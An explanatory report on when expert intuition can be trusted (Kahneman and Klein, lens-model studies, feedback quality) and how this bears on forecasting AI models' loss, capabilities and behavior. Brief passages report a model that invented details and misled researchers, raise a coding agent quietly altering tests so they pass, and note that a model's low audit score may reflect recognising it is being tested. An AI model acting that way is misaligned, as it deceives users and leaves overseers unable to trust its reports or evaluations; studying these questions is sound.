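# Feedback, Regularity and Expert Intuition About AI Training Loss, Capabilities and Behavior

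## Two conditions for trusting expert intuition, and three things AI researchers predict

Expert intuition is the judgment an experienced person makes quickly, without working through the reasons. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust it. An experienced fire captain can often sense that a house is about to collapse, but an experienced stock trader, who may feel just as sure, cannot tell which share will rise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposite sides of the argument, jointly concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has learned it through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

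Before researchers commit computing power to a new large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, they have to forecast how accurately it will predict text, what it will be able to do and how it will behave once people use it. They usually forecast the accuracy of text prediction well, the abilities less well and the behavior worst. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why. Text prediction improves along regular curves, and researchers get an exact measurement from every training run within days or weeks. Behavior varies with the situation, and researchers learn about it late and incompletely. If that is the whole explanation, better feedback should make behavior more predictable, but it will help less than hoped if there are other causes.

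### Intuition as recognition

Klein's trust in experts came from watching them work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied firefighting commanders and found that they usually generated only one option, not the two the researchers had expected them to compare. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, used it if it seemed to work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and moved to another only if they couldn't fix it. Klein became a leading figure in naturalistic decision making, a school that studies experts at work and tries to identify the cues they use. One of its studies looked at neonatal intensive care nurses, who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

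Kahneman learned the opposite lesson as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview, and felt he knew each one well enough to predict their career. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman still felt he had insight into the candidates after seeing these results, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity. He had read a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl that reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman's school of research, known as heuristics and biases, went on to catalog the errors of intuitive judgment.

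A definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players, allowed Kahneman and Klein to agree. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Intuition, in Simon's words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." By one estimate they cite, a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. The nurse who sees that an infant is ill recognizes it in the same way that anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired.

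Two requirements follow from this definition. The situation must contain something to recognize, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it.

Kahneman and Klein's first condition is a high-validity environment, where cues that an observer could in principle identify have a stable relationship to what happens next. Experts don't have to be able to name the cues. A burning building probably shows early signs that it will collapse, but there is probably no public sign of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on it. An environment can have high validity even when luck matters a good deal. In poker, for example, skilled players find favorable bets more often but still lose many hands.

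The learning condition requires prolonged practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe as "both rapid and unequivocal." Practice cannot make up for an irregular environment. Philip Tetlock followed highly educated political forecasters for years and found their long-range predictions no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible. Practice is still necessary when the environment is regular. Fire obeys the same physics in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding as in a house, but a crew that has never met such a fire has no stored pattern to match. The psychologist James Shanteau identified similar favorable conditions in 1992 by comparing professions where experts did well with those where they did badly.

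Confidence is a poor guide to whether these requirements hold. People cannot tell by introspection whether an impression came from a learned pattern or a crude shortcut, because both feel effortless. Confidence tends to be higher when the available information is consistent, so a few weak clues that agree can leave a judge very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise examining the environment and the judge's history of learning it, and giving little weight to the judge's confidence.

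They add that skill rarely covers a whole profession, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its stock is underpriced. Kahneman was most concerned with professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and carry the resulting confidence into long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." AI researchers can make the same error. Someone who forecast a model's text-prediction accuracy to within a small margin may also be asked by colleagues how the model will treat a distressed user, but success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the other.

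### Pretraining loss, capability and disposition

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

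Pretraining loss is the average error that the model makes, before any post-training, when it predicts text that developers kept out of the training data. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the power L. In the example it equals 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two measures as equivalent; he is chief scientist at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. His counterpart at Anthropic, the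 developer of Claude, stresses what the number leaves out. Loss measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text, writes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

To predict loss, a team might train a series of small models, plot each model's loss against the computing power used to train it, and extend the curve to a model that uses a hundred times more. The team writes down the expected loss, trains the large model and compares the result with the prediction. The curve is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical curve as a power law, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Dozens of measured points,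 spanning several orders of magnitude, lie very close to that line.

Such a forecast concerns one planned run with known ingredients. It does not predict how fast loss will fall from year to year, which also depends on how much companies spend and what methods they invent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A researcher who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later rate of decline by a factor of about seven, even if every forecast for an individual run had been exact.

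A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up to do its best. Researchers usually measure it by the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Ganguli and colleagues take three-digit addition as an example. Among versions of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered less than 1% of the problems correctly. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. Predicting this capability would have meant estimating the score at 175 billion parameters from the results up to 13 billion. That would have been hard because the earlier scores gave little sign of such a large jump. The example is direct evidence about how scores changed with model size, but only indirect evidence about forecasters, because it does not record anyone trying and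 failing to predict the result.

A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, whatever else it could do. Ganguli and colleagues asked an experimental assistant with 52 billion parameters to tell them something offensive. It listed offenses by other AI systems and invented several of the details. When the researchers asked whether the examples were correct, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask. Predicting its disposition would have meant saying beforehand whether it would comply, refuse or respond in some other way, as it did here. The stakes are higher for current models. One such question is whether a coding agent that cannot make a program pass its tests will report the failure or quietly alter the tests, and how often.

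Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A forecaster could not have told from the loss alone which of the three was the most capable.

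### The predictability gradient

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave an early and influential statement of the contrast. They argued that large models have predictable loss, but that nobody can predict their specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. They thought predictable returns encourage companies to invest in larger models, while the unpredictability makes it hard to foresee what will happen when those models reach the public.

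They argued that both halves can be true because loss is an average over a very broad range of text, and any particular task is a tiny slice of that range. Performance on one task can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly, much as the temperature on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season. Deployed behavior is also hard to predict, because users may type anything and the model may reply with anything. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could steer it to any topic. No developer can try every input before release, so some behavior is discovered only when a user happens to provoke it.

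In the resulting pattern, which this report calls the predictability gradient, loss is easier to predict than capabilities, and capabilities are easier to predict than deployed behavior. Ganguli and colleagues distinguished only between loss and everything else, and did not rank capabilities against behavior. Later work supports their distinction. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), by Schaeffer and colleagues, opens by contrasting the well-established literature on pretraining performance with the lack of predictable scaling on the tasks that people care about. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity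 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky offered no survey of past forecasts to support this sweeping claim.

Two of the gradient's exceptions matter for explaining it. First, broad measures of capability can be quite regular. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 models with downloadable weights from the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. A linear formula accounted for 90% of the variation, but Ivanov fitted it to those same 19 models, so we don't know how well it would predict the next model's score. Second, some behavior is regular. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text, meaning how much of it was rude or disrespectful, rose smoothly with model size. This was an average over many replies, and any single reply could still be surprising.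 Part of the gradient may therefore reflect how broad a quantity researchers choose to predict, whether it concerns loss, capabilities or behavior.

### Two meanings of "validity"

Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean how strongly the cues available in an environment are related to the outcome. In test design, a test has "construct validity" if it measures what it is meant to measure. To keep the two apart, this report uses "environmental validity" for Kahneman and Klein's term.

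Environmental validity and construct validity can each be present without the other. Suppose that scores on a multiple-choice science exam rise smoothly with computing power, but that models earn many of their points by spotting clumsy wrong answers. Environmental validity is high because anyone can forecast the score, but construct validity is low because the score is a poor measure of scientific ability. A researcher could get fast, clear feedback on these forecasts for years and become very good at predicting scores without learning to predict scientific ability.

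The problem is sharper for dispositions. Anthropic ran automated audits on four related models and scored each for misaligned behavior, with lower scores better. 机器之心 reports that the scores fell steadily as the underlying pretrained models grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The pattern is regular but rests on only four models. Fable 5.2 also scored highest on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Its low misalignment score may therefore reflect better conduct or better recognition of audits, and Kaplan treats the evidence as preliminary. More audits of the same kind would add feedback but would not show which explanation is correct.

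### Three questions about prediction

Discussions of how well experts predict AI tend to conflate three questions: how accurate the best available forecast is, how accurate experts are when they rely on their own judgment, and how confident they feel.

Formulas often forecast better than people who know the subject. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Formulas have the advantage in very noisy environments, because they apply weak cues consistently, and in very regular ones, where people err only through lapses of attention. Predicting pretraining loss looks like the second case. An accurate scaling-law forecast is therefore no evidence that the researcher who ran the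 calculation could have guessed the loss intuitively, which is the ability Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about.

Earlier debates over when AI will match human abilities show how easily these questions are confused. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on research into bias and expertise to argue that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is the kind of task experts do poorly. It also reported that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts in a database of 95 such predictions. The data do not support this second claim, which concerns unaided judgment. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree, though their theoretical argument does not depend on the spreadsheet. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) was more hopeful.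 It acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but noted that long-run progress in many technologies, including several areas of AI, had been impressively regular, and that experts could use such trends. But when an expert extends a trend line, the accuracy comes from the formula, so this too leaves the quality of the expert's intuition unknown.

Researchers' confidence in their intuitions has to be measured separately from their accuracy. Kahneman felt sure of his predictions about officer candidates even though they were close to worthless, and a researcher can also have good hunches but little faith in them. Surveys that ask only how certain researchers are about a model's future behavior cannot show whether they are right.

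The predictability gradient usually describes the accuracy of the best available forecast, whereas Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain the accuracy of human judgment. Their article partly connects the two. They write that building a good prediction formula requires a suitable list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that the formula does not go out of date. A field that meets these requirements also provides much of what people need to learn good judgment. Loss has a short list of variables and an exact outcome, and small training runs provide similar cases cheaply. For behavior after release, researchers often lack an agreed measure, and each new model or use changes what counts as a similar case. But a formula can also fail for reasons that have little to do with whether people can learn from experience. Even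 with good feedback, predicting one rare action is a harder statistical problem than predicting an average over a vast body of text.

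## How regularity and feedback turn experience into skill

A person may predict badly because the outcome is unpredictable or because they have not learned to predict it. Psychologists can measure the two causes separately with a method derived from Egon Brunswik's 1952 "lens model". Brunswik treated a judgment and the thing being judged as both depending on the same cues. A weather forecaster, for example, predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature, the cloud cover and the wind. The forecast is more accurate the more closely its relationship to these cues matches the relationship between the cues and tomorrow's temperature.

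### The lens model equation

To apply the model, a researcher might collect a hundred days of forecasts and record the cues, the forecast and the actual temperature for each day. The researcher then fits two linear equations to the same cues, one for the outcome and one for the judgment:

Y_e = Σ β_e,j X_j + ε_e

Y_s = Σ β_s,j X_j + ε_s

X_j is the value of cue j, and each β is the weight that the cue carries, either in the environment (e) or in the judge's mind (s). The ε terms are whatever the weighted cues leave unexplained. The accuracy of the judgments follows from an equation that L. R. Tucker published in 1964:

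r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) explain its terms in *Determinants of linear judgment*. All five are correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the actual outcomes.
- R_e, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the actual outcomes and the values that the first equation gives for them. It puts a number on environmental validity.
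- G, matching, is the correlation between the values that the two equations give. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the right proportions.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the values that the second equation gives. It falls if the judge weights the same cues differently on different days.
- C is the correlation between the parts that the two equations leave unexplained.

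When C is zero, accuracy is G × R_e × R_s. Suppose a forecaster has learned the cues well and applies them steadily, so that G and R_s are both 0.9. In a very regular environment, with R_e at 0.95, the forecaster's accuracy is about 0.77. In an irregular one, with R_e at 0.3, the same skill produces an accuracy of only 0.24. A poor learner, with G at 0.5 and R_s at 0.7, would have an accuracy of 0.33 in the regular environment.

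Someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes would have trouble telling the skilled forecaster in the irregular environment from the poor learner in the regular one. But with perfect weights and consistency, the skilled forecaster could improve only from 0.24 to 0.3, while the poor learner could improve from 0.33 to 0.95.

C matters when experts notice a cue that the researcher didn't list. If C were 0.5 for the skilled forecaster in the irregular environment, the last term of the equation would add about 0.21, raising accuracy from 0.24 to 0.45. R_e therefore measures only how well the listed cues predict the outcome. The neonatal nurses who recognized infections from signs missing from the medical literature would probably have shown a high C in a study that used only the textbook signs, and the environment would have looked less regular than it was.

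### How accurate people are, and why

In 2007, Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments, from laboratory puzzles to clinical diagnosis. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, environmental predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80, so the typical judge did reasonably well at a fairly predictable task. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

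Inconsistency made these judges considerably less accurate. In a procedure called bootstrapping, a researcher replaces a person with a linear equation fitted to that person's own judgments. The equation uses the same weights as the person but applies them consistently. The equations' average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Equations built from the clinicians' own decisions were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians were.

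Across all the tasks, predictability had almost no correlation with either matching or consistency, which fits poorly with the idea that people learn better where the world is more regular. People learned the right weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, and noise reduced their accuracy mainly by lowering the maximum accuracy possible. In real workplaces and other natural settings, however, judges were more consistent when the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52 over 45 tasks), although their matching was not reliably better.

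Achievement also varied more closely with matching (0.77) and consistency (0.52) than with predictability (0.40). These figures don't show that regularity matters little, because most of the tasks were fairly predictable and the sample had too few very unpredictable ones to measure how much they hurt achievement. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews of this kind failed to correct properly for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have distorted their comparisons between types of task. The broad averages are more reliable than those comparisons.

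Experience alone was not associated with higher achievement. Experts averaged 0.49 across 27 tasks, against 0.56 for novices, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable. After allowing for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their rules more consistently than novices but did not weight the cues any better. Experts did have a higher C, 0.17 against 0.03, which may reflect knowledge not covered by the researchers' lists of cues.

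### What feedback has to be like

If years of experience don't guarantee well-chosen weights, poor feedback may be the reason. A judge may see too few outcomes or see them too late. The outcomes may also be unclear, depend heavily on chance, or cover only some kinds of cases.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that weather forecasters who give a numerical chance of rain learn within a day whether it rained, and make such forecasts for years. In a 1977 study they cite, it rained on 90% of the occasions when meteorologists had given a 90% chance. Stewart et al. (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. The forecasters agreed closely with one another and did better than a forecasting model then in operational use.

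Weather forecasters do worse on rarer events. An event that occurs on one day in a hundred gives a daily forecaster only three or four examples a year. *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reports a study of microbursts, brief and violent downdrafts that can bring down an aircraft. The forecasters had worked together for years, but when they watched storms develop under their usual working conditions, they showed almost no agreement about the warning sign they considered most important. They agreed modestly when researchers gave them exact values for the signs, so part of the problem was reading the storm itself. In a related experiment on hail, a simple weighted sum of the cues closely reproduced the meteorologists' forecasts and captured most of their skill. It is unclear why forecasters do worse on hail than on rain. They see fewer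 hailstorms than rainy days, but the signs of hail may also be less reliable.

Delay makes it harder to connect a judgment with its result. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of life insurance. An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant, but any claim usually comes many years later. By then the underwriter has handled many other applications and may not remember why this one seemed safe. Emergency physicians have a milder version of this problem. They see whether a patient survives the night, but often not how the patient does over the following year.

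Noise is the part of an outcome that comes from chance. To study its effect, psychologists show a participant several cues, ask for a prediction, reveal the correct answer and repeat the process many times. Seeing the correct answer, called outcome feedback, helps people in simple tasks with two cues. Studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that it does not help in complex, uncertain tasks, and a 1973 experiment by Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues found that it could make learning worse. One likely reason is that even the best rule is often wrong when outcomes are noisy. A learner who changes how much weight to give each cue after every error will keep abandoning good rules and make less consistent predictions.

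Karelaia and Hogarth could compare performance before and after practice in well over a hundred tasks. Participants practiced on about 100 cases on average, and their achievement rose from 0.41 to 0.59. The gain depended on what they learned along the way:

| What participants received | Achievement before practice | Average gain | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.33 | 0.26 | 10 |
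| The correct answer after each judgment | 0.44 | 0.15 | 99 |
| Information about their own weights | 0.34 | 0.21 | 25 |
| Information about the true weights | 0.23 | 0.29 | 33 |

People in the table improved more with no feedback than with outcome feedback, but only ten tasks had no feedback, and the outcome-feedback groups started higher and had less room to improve. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that outcome feedback helped. Information about the true weights did improve the combination of matching and consistency. However, a hundred cases is not much practice. Weather forecasters see thousands of outcomes, and their success suggests that outcome feedback can work when there is enough of it and the person already has sound training.

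Clear feedback can still be too coarse to learn from. Kahneman learned from the officer school's statistics that his assessments had failed, but not which signs to look for instead, or whether useful signs existed. He stayed confident despite the statistics, and overconfidence can also keep people from using available help. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could look at the answers of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation.

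Unlike noisy feedback, ambiguous feedback leaves the judge unsure what the outcome was or what it implies about the judgment. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a patient had the diagnosed condition. If the patient recovers, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient may have improved for another reason. Bolger cites a review of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, which found that training made judgments significantly more accurate but further experience made almost no difference. Graduate students did as well as people with years of practice. This fits the laboratory results, because training supplies knowledge about the task that clinicians would struggle to learn from their own ambiguous cases.

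### Selective feedback

In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analyzed the problem of incomplete feedback. In their example, as Larrick and Feiler recount it, a manager hires some applicants and rejects others. The manager later sees how the employees perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Suppose that 200 people apply, the manager hires the 100 who interview best, and 70 of them do well. If 70 of the 100 rejected applicants would also have done well, the interview contributed nothing, but the manager has no way to find this out and may think the interview works. Training new employees makes the error harder to detect, since some will succeed because of the training and the manager can take their success as proof of good selection. Hiring more people the same way will not correct the mistake. To test the interview, the manager would have to hire some people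 who did badly in it.

Feedback can also be complete for some cases and partial for others. A shopkeeper with unsold stock at the end of the month knows exactly how many customers wanted the product, but one who sold out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. In experiments by Daniel Feiler and two colleagues, people who learned from sales records of this kind came to underestimate average demand, even when they had training in supply-chain management and earned rewards for accuracy.

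Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) conclude in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that bad habits of judgment can last indefinitely if people cannot learn properly from what happens to them. High stakes do not necessarily help, because wanting to be right does not give people the feedback they lack. Einhorn and Hogarth also cite evidence that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

### Kind and wicked environments

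Hogarth later called the two extremes kind and wicked environments. In a kind environment, people get clear and immediate feedback, as tennis players do when a drop shot lands or fails. Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest environments to a video game, in which regular rules, quick results and low-stakes failures encourage players to experiment. In a wicked environment, feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late.

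Kahneman and Klein use "wicked" more narrowly, for settings where people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. The narrower sense is useful because it distinguishes misleading feedback, which can make a person steadily more confident in a mistake, from rare or missing feedback, which may leave them ignorant.

Hogarth's best-known example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early 20th-century hospital doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and many of them fell ill.

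By most ordinary standards the doctor had good feedback, because he saw many cases and typhoid was not hard to recognize once it developed. But the outcomes were not independent of his own examinations. If he had predicted the illness without touching anyone, his record would have shown how accurate his hunches were.

The doctor's case is more extreme than the hiring manager's because the doctor's examinations changed the outcomes themselves, while the manager's choices determine which outcomes become visible. Both records look like evidence of skill, but neither can count as evidence until someone changes the procedure.

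### Shanteau's list and predictions about AI

The quality of feedback is one of several features that separate professions with real expertise from those without it. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they studied experts in different fields. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking and problem solving had concentrated on experts in static subjects such as physics.

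Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts were among the professions in which Shanteau found good performance. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts were among those who did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. Ten features of the task distinguished the two groups:

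| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behavior |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
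| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can use objective analysis | They have only subjective analysis |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The contrast between judging things and judging behavior is the most suggestive one for predicting what an AI system will do. A grain inspector judges a sample that stays the same during the inspection, and a laboratory can check the result. But a parole board judges what a person will do months later in circumstances it cannot foresee. People's behavior is hard to predict because many hidden factors influence it, as Larrick and Feiler note in discussing Shanteau's argument.

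But the list does not prove that behavior itself is what makes judgment hard, because the features tend to occur together. Someone who judges behavior usually also faces a less predictable problem, poorer feedback and fewer objective tests, and a comparison of professions cannot easily separate their effects. There are also exceptions. Forecasters predict rain well even though the weather changes constantly. Soil judges work with a static material that they can send to a laboratory, but Bolger describes a study in which expert soil judges relied on irrelevant materials in their samples. He suggests that those materials may be useful in other tasks they often perform.

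Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied Shanteau's list to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. They found that almost every feature of the task was unfavorable to expertise. The only clear advantage was that people expect and tolerate errors. The event had never happened, so forecasters had no similar cases to learn from, and most would wait decades to find out whether they were right.

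They compared this assessment with a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. After leaving out dates beyond 2100, they calculated a standard deviation of about 26 years and found no sign that opinions were converging. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. Most of the forecasts had to be far off because they disagreed so much. One would expect this from Shanteau's list, but it does not show which unfavorable feature was responsible. The comparison between experts and non-experts adds no support because it comes from the 2012 analysis with the spreadsheet error.

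Armstrong and colleagues also examined a case where the forecasters had plenty of relevant experience. In 1955 four researchers proposed the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organizers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Both had received years of direct feedback about what computers could and couldn't do. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but it proved badly wrong. A decade later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade.

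This pair of forecasts shows how feedback on one task can mislead people about a task that only resembles it. The organizers had learned which calculations a computer could manage, but they had little experience of getting one to understand a sentence, and they couldn't tell from their earlier successes how much harder that would be. A single pair of forecasts can't show that outsiders generally do better.

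Armstrong and colleagues suggest that forecasters can move a problem toward the favorable side of the list by breaking it into parts, or by building a simple model and using its prediction. They also distinguish progress that comes from more effort, which they call grind, from progress that needs a new idea. Grind is easier to forecast because the work of many engineers averages out to a fairly steady rate, whereas new ideas can't be scheduled.

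### Four combinations of regularity and feedback

People develop skilled intuition in highly regular environments with dense feedback, as chess masters and forecasters of tomorrow's temperature do. Their confidence may also become well calibrated, as it did for the meteorologists whose 90% forecasts came true 90% of the time.

When the environment is regular but feedback is sparse, individuals tend to judge poorly even though good predictions are possible. A life insurance underwriter, for example, sees too few deaths, too late, to learn much from personal experience, but a company can pool the records of many thousands of customers and find stable patterns in them. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. Medical students likewise learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they see patients of their own. A field can make up for sparse individual feedback if somebody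 gathers the cases and teaches the results. Better formulas or better training can bring large gains in such environments.

Frequent feedback does little to build skill in an irregular environment, because there are few stable patterns to learn. Share prices, for example, change all day, but almost at random. Traders who keep careful records can at least discover that they have no edge. Those who remember their wins and explain away their losses may come to see patterns in noise, and frequent feedback gives them more chances to do so.

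When a field lacks both regularity and feedback, people have no pattern to learn and no record that would show this. Long-range political forecasting comes close, since a forecaster may have retired by the time the result is known. Experts in such a field can stay confident for a whole career because no result comes soon enough, or is clear enough, to contradict them.

All four outcomes assume that the feedback is accurate, even if it is sparse. The typhoid doctor often found out whether his patients developed the disease, and the disease has real early symptoms, but he still learned the wrong lesson.

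Experts may forecast poorly because the environment is irregular or because their feedback is bad, and their record alone does not show which. One test is to fit a formula to past cases and try it on new ones. If it does much better than the experts, there was a pattern they failed to learn or to apply consistently. Another test is to give the experts faster and more complete feedback and see whether they improve. If neither the formula nor the feedback produces better forecasts, the environment is probably irregular, although everyone may have overlooked a useful cue.

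## Pretraining loss: fast, cheap and precise feedback

Of the three things AI researchers try to predict, pretraining loss comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Researchers usually forecast a large model's loss by extrapolating from the losses of smaller models, and they find out within weeks or months how far off they were.

### What a researcher sees during a training run

A training run has many thousands of steps. At each step, the model predicts every token in a batch of perhaps 4 million, and the training program averages the errors and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce them. The average appears at once as a new point on a chart. If a step takes ten seconds, the researcher gets more than 8,000 points a day. Every thousand steps or so, the program also tests the model on the same held-out text, so any change in the score comes from the model.

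The loss curve falls steeply in the first hours and then flattens. Researchers can't read the final loss directly from the middle of the curve, because developers usually lower the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. To check whether a run is healthy, researchers compare it with an earlier run at the same stage.

Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. *PaLM* (2022), by Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues at Google, describes about 20 such spikes during the training of a model with 540 billion parameters. The researchers went back to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. They then took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different saved copy. No spike appeared, so the text caused spikes only when the model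 was in a particular state. The researchers could return to nearly the same situation and try something different, which a fire commander can't do during a fire.

Small experiments produce results much sooner. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. The first run took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors, and within about a year entrants had cut that to less than three minutes. Someone with an idea for a better training method can now test it dozens of times in an afternoon.

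### How precise the measurement is

The error on a single token varies a great deal. A model may be almost certain of the word that follows "the United States of" but have little idea which name will open a new story. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. The standard error of their average is this spread divided by the square root of the number of tokens. With 10 million held-out tokens, it is

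3 / √10,000,000 ≈ 0.001 nats

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because neighboring tokens are not independent. A passage of dense legal prose, for example, is hard to predict throughout. If the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents whose average losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, this adds an uncertainty of 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002 nats. The combined standard error is a little over 0.002 nats, about a tenth of a percent of a typical loss on web text.

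Comparisons between models are even more precise. Both models are evaluated on the same documents, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of the variation in document difficulty.

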